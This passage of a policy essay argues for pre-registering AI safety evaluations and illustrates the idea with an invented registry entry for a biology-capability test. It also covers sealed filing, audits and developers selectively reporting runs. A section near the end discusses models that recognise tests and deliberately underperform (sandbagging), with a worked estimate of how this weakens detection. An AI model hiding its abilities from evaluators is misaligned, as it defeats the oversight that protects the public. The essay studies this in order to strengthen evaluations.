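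Other results were less reassuring. In the cell culture task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the figures were 80% and 63%, a significant difference. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the data were also consistent with no effect. A developer might prefer to quote the first result, and a campaigner the last. Because Hong and colleagues had registered the primary outcome, readers can see that neither side chose it after seeing the results.

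A developer's entry could be much shorter. This one covers the invented test from earlier, in which a model attempted 100 laboratory problems:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Registered on | 1 March 2027, before the first scored run |
| Model version | The version intended for release, with its safeguards off; any retraining requires a new entry |
| Task set | 100 unpublished laboratory problems, with a sealed copy at the UK AI Security Institute |
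| Attempts | Ten per problem, with web search; one success is enough |
| Runs | Three, all reported, including any the developer abandons |
| Marking | Two biologists who do not know which model wrote the answers |
| Main outcome | Average share of problems solved |
| Threshold | 20%; at or above this, no release without stronger safeguards |
| Sensitivity check | The same test on a model known to have the dangerous ability |
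| Results due | On release or by 1 June 2027, whichever comes first |
| Permitted redactions | The problems, the correct answers and the model's responses, but not the score, number of runs, threshold or dates |

In the earlier example, the model solved 65% of the problems with ten attempts and its safeguards off, but only 4% with one attempt and its safeguards on. If the developer published only the 4%, anyone could look up the entry and see that the registered result was missing. Because the deadline is fixed, the omission would be visible even if the developer used the model only internally.

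The entry would also expose a developer that repeated the test until it got a low score. Suppose a model solves 22% of the problems on average under these conditions, just above the 20% threshold. A single run would fall below the threshold about 28% of the time, but the lowest of five runs would do so about 80% of the time. If the developer had to report every run, it could not present the lowest as typical.

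The registry entry would be much less useful against a developer that chose an easy test. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based biology questions and found that AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. In a real laboratory, Hong's team found no difference on its primary outcome. A developer that had privately tried both kinds of test could register only the laboratory one, follow its plan exactly and report a reassuring result. The entry also wouldn't reveal poor prompts or invented figures.

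Keeping the questions from the developer is one defence against rehearsal. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) sets out a protocol for checking claims that AI research agents have made useful improvements. An evaluator keeps the reference data and final scores private until the agent's answer is fixed, and counts every audit that starts, including unfinished ones. A safety institute could similarly withhold the laboratory problems until the developer had registered its method. The developer could still practise on similar problems, but it would no longer know exactly which test its model would pass.

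### Cheap tests and changing models

A drug company runs a limited number of trials, but an AI developer may run thousands of small tests while training a model. Evaluators also keep changing their methods. UK AISI calls model evaluation "a new and rapidly evolving science". If developers had to register every test, they would lose time, and readers would have to search through thousands of trivial entries.

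A better rule would cover only tests that help decide whether to release a model. Developers could explore as freely as they do now, then register a final test once they had settled on a method. Registering need not take long. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), a study of a technique for adjusting models' behaviour, registered every paid experiment in advance, including what it would conclude from an unfavourable result. Software then checked the registered rules against the results. Two of the rules led to conclusions the researchers would have preferred to avoid, which suggests that the plans constrained them.

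The difficulty is deciding which tests developers must register, because a developer could run a test, dislike the score and call the test exploratory. The law could prevent this by letting developers cite only registered tests as evidence that a model is safe to release, much as journal editors refuse to publish unregistered trials. It would still need to separately require developers to report any serious danger they found in any test. Otherwise they could discover a danger in an exploratory test and leave it out of the registered one.

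Models may also change after the test. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers adjust the model and the software around it. Studies with human participants are especially slow. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, by which time developers had released several newer models.

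Naming the model version in the register entry would at least stop a developer from presenting an old result as a test of a new model. Companies that modify a drug already have to run new studies to show that the earlier evidence still applies. An AI register would need a rule for which changes are large enough to require another test, and developers would have an incentive to describe large changes as small ones.

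*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests using automated test scores to forecast how much a new model would help someone cause harm. Developers would then run slow human studies only as spot checks, or when the forecast crossed a threshold. This would save a lot of time if the forecasts were accurate. The computer-based and laboratory studies in biology had contrasting results, which is a reason for caution, although they used different tasks and participants.

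### Hazardous tests and sealed filing

Publishing a full test plan could help an attacker. It could also spoil the test, because a developer might train its next model on the questions, deliberately or by accident. The blog post on a database of safety experiments warns that gaps in a register could point a novice towards dangerous research. If researchers registered an experiment and then published nothing, readers might guess that it had succeeded.

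The most promising answer is sealed filing. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that national AI safety institutes run a secure pre-registration service, with restricted access and an independent review of the method before data collection starts. In the biological example, the institute would receive the whole plan. The public would see that a biological test existed, when the developer had registered it, what the threshold was and when the results were due, none of which would tell an attacker how to make a virus.

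Sealed filing makes the public depend on the institute to check what is filed. European drug regulators did not notice that sponsors had uploaded empty reports, and outsiders found them only because the files were public. An AI safety institute with a sealed archive could be just as inattentive, and nobody outside would know. The public part of the entry should include the final score and number of runs, so that anyone can see whether a result is late or has changed. If the institute allows further redactions, it could be required to say whether they affect the conclusion, as METR does in some of its reports.

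### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a drug, an AI model may recognise when it is being tested. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models can deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Pre-registration does not prevent this, and a detailed public plan could make it worse if later models learned about the test from their training data.

The sensitivity check in the entry helps, but it can overstate how many dangerous models a test catches. Suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If we start out thinking that a model has a 50% chance of being dangerous, a clean result reduces that to 10%. But if a dangerous model recognises the test and hides its ability half the time, the test catches only 45% of such models, and a clean result reduces the chance to only 38%. The check would not reveal this lower sensitivity unless the model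 used in the check also hid its ability.

This is a serious problem for safety evaluations, but it affects unregistered tests just as much. It gives regulators a reason not to treat a pass on a registered test as proof of safety, but it doesn't justify developers hiding how many tests they ran.

### Whether a register would discourage testing

Polinsky and Shavell argue that compulsory disclosure can discourage testing. Their argument applies more strongly to AI than to new drugs, because American law does not require an AI developer to run any particular test. McKernon and colleagues' registry could discourage testing in this way, since developers would have to report their tests but not to run any.

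A government could reduce the problem by requiring at least one registered test for each major risk, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The EU is already closer to this. Carro and colleagues point out that its code of practice requires signatories to run state-of-the-art evaluations of the most serious risks, so requiring registration as well should deter less testing there than in the United States. A required test can still be weak, so an independent reviewer would have to approve its design. The service proposed by Vaccaro and colleagues would include such a review.

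### Who could turn away an unregistered test

Applied Clinical Trials (2026), a trade magazine, credits journal editors and regulators with reinforcing the medical registers, which now list more than 450,000 studies. AI has no equivalent to either group. Developers publish system cards on their own websites, and no agency has to approve a model before release. In 2026 The Next Web reported that Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic were letting the US Commerce Department test models before release, but the arrangement was voluntary and the department's testing office had no statutory authority.

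Academic conferences could take on part of the editors' role. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues do not require pre-registration and argues that they should. Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to require that papers making major safety claims be reproducible. Such rules could improve academic research, but a developer can sell a model without a conference paper and could publish its safety claims elsewhere.

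Customers have more influence. McKernon and colleagues would require businesses to check that a model is registered before using it, and the same check could cover its safety tests. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require outside audits of the AI they buy, especially for health and defence, and require developers to carry explicit insurance against AI risks. Like the journal editors' rule, a purchasing rule would make developers register tests before they knew the results, while they still hoped to win the contract.

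However, a government that badly wants the newest model might waive the rule, and an AI regulator might be as reluctant as the FDA to impose fines. The EU's AI Office is probably the best existing candidate to run a compulsory scheme, because it already receives developers' reports and the AI Act allows large fines. But the rules would have to change before the office could demand a list of planned tests.

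### Audits and access for outside testers

Outside audits could address some of the register's weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues propose audits in which independent experts examine private records, interview staff and check a developer's safety claims. They describe four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and at the highest an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They say the two highest levels are not yet feasible.

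An auditor can find things that a registry entry would not show, such as a private trial run, a badly written prompt or a false score. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it saw five passages that the company had removed from the public version and a draft of an internal review. It also asked the company more than two dozen questions.

Giving independent testers access solves a different problem, because it lets someone other than the developer choose the test. Hong's team compared participants with and without access to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off, and published a result that none of those companies had selected. But outsiders often get access too late, or for too short a time, to influence a release.

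Registration is still needed with either approach. An auditor who relies on the company for a list of tests may never learn about one that went badly. Auditors can also be selective, particularly if the company pays them and can choose someone else next time. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors pre-register their evaluation protocols. They also want auditors to be free to follow up surprises. Registration allows this as long as the report separates planned tests from later ones, as Hong and colleagues did.

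If a government could adopt only one of these measures, thorough audits would probably catch more than a register, because AI tests are easy to rehearse in private. A register would be cheaper, though, and would cover developers that never invite an auditor in. The two would work best together, because an auditor could compare the registered tests with the company's computing logs and ask about any large test that appeared only in the logs.
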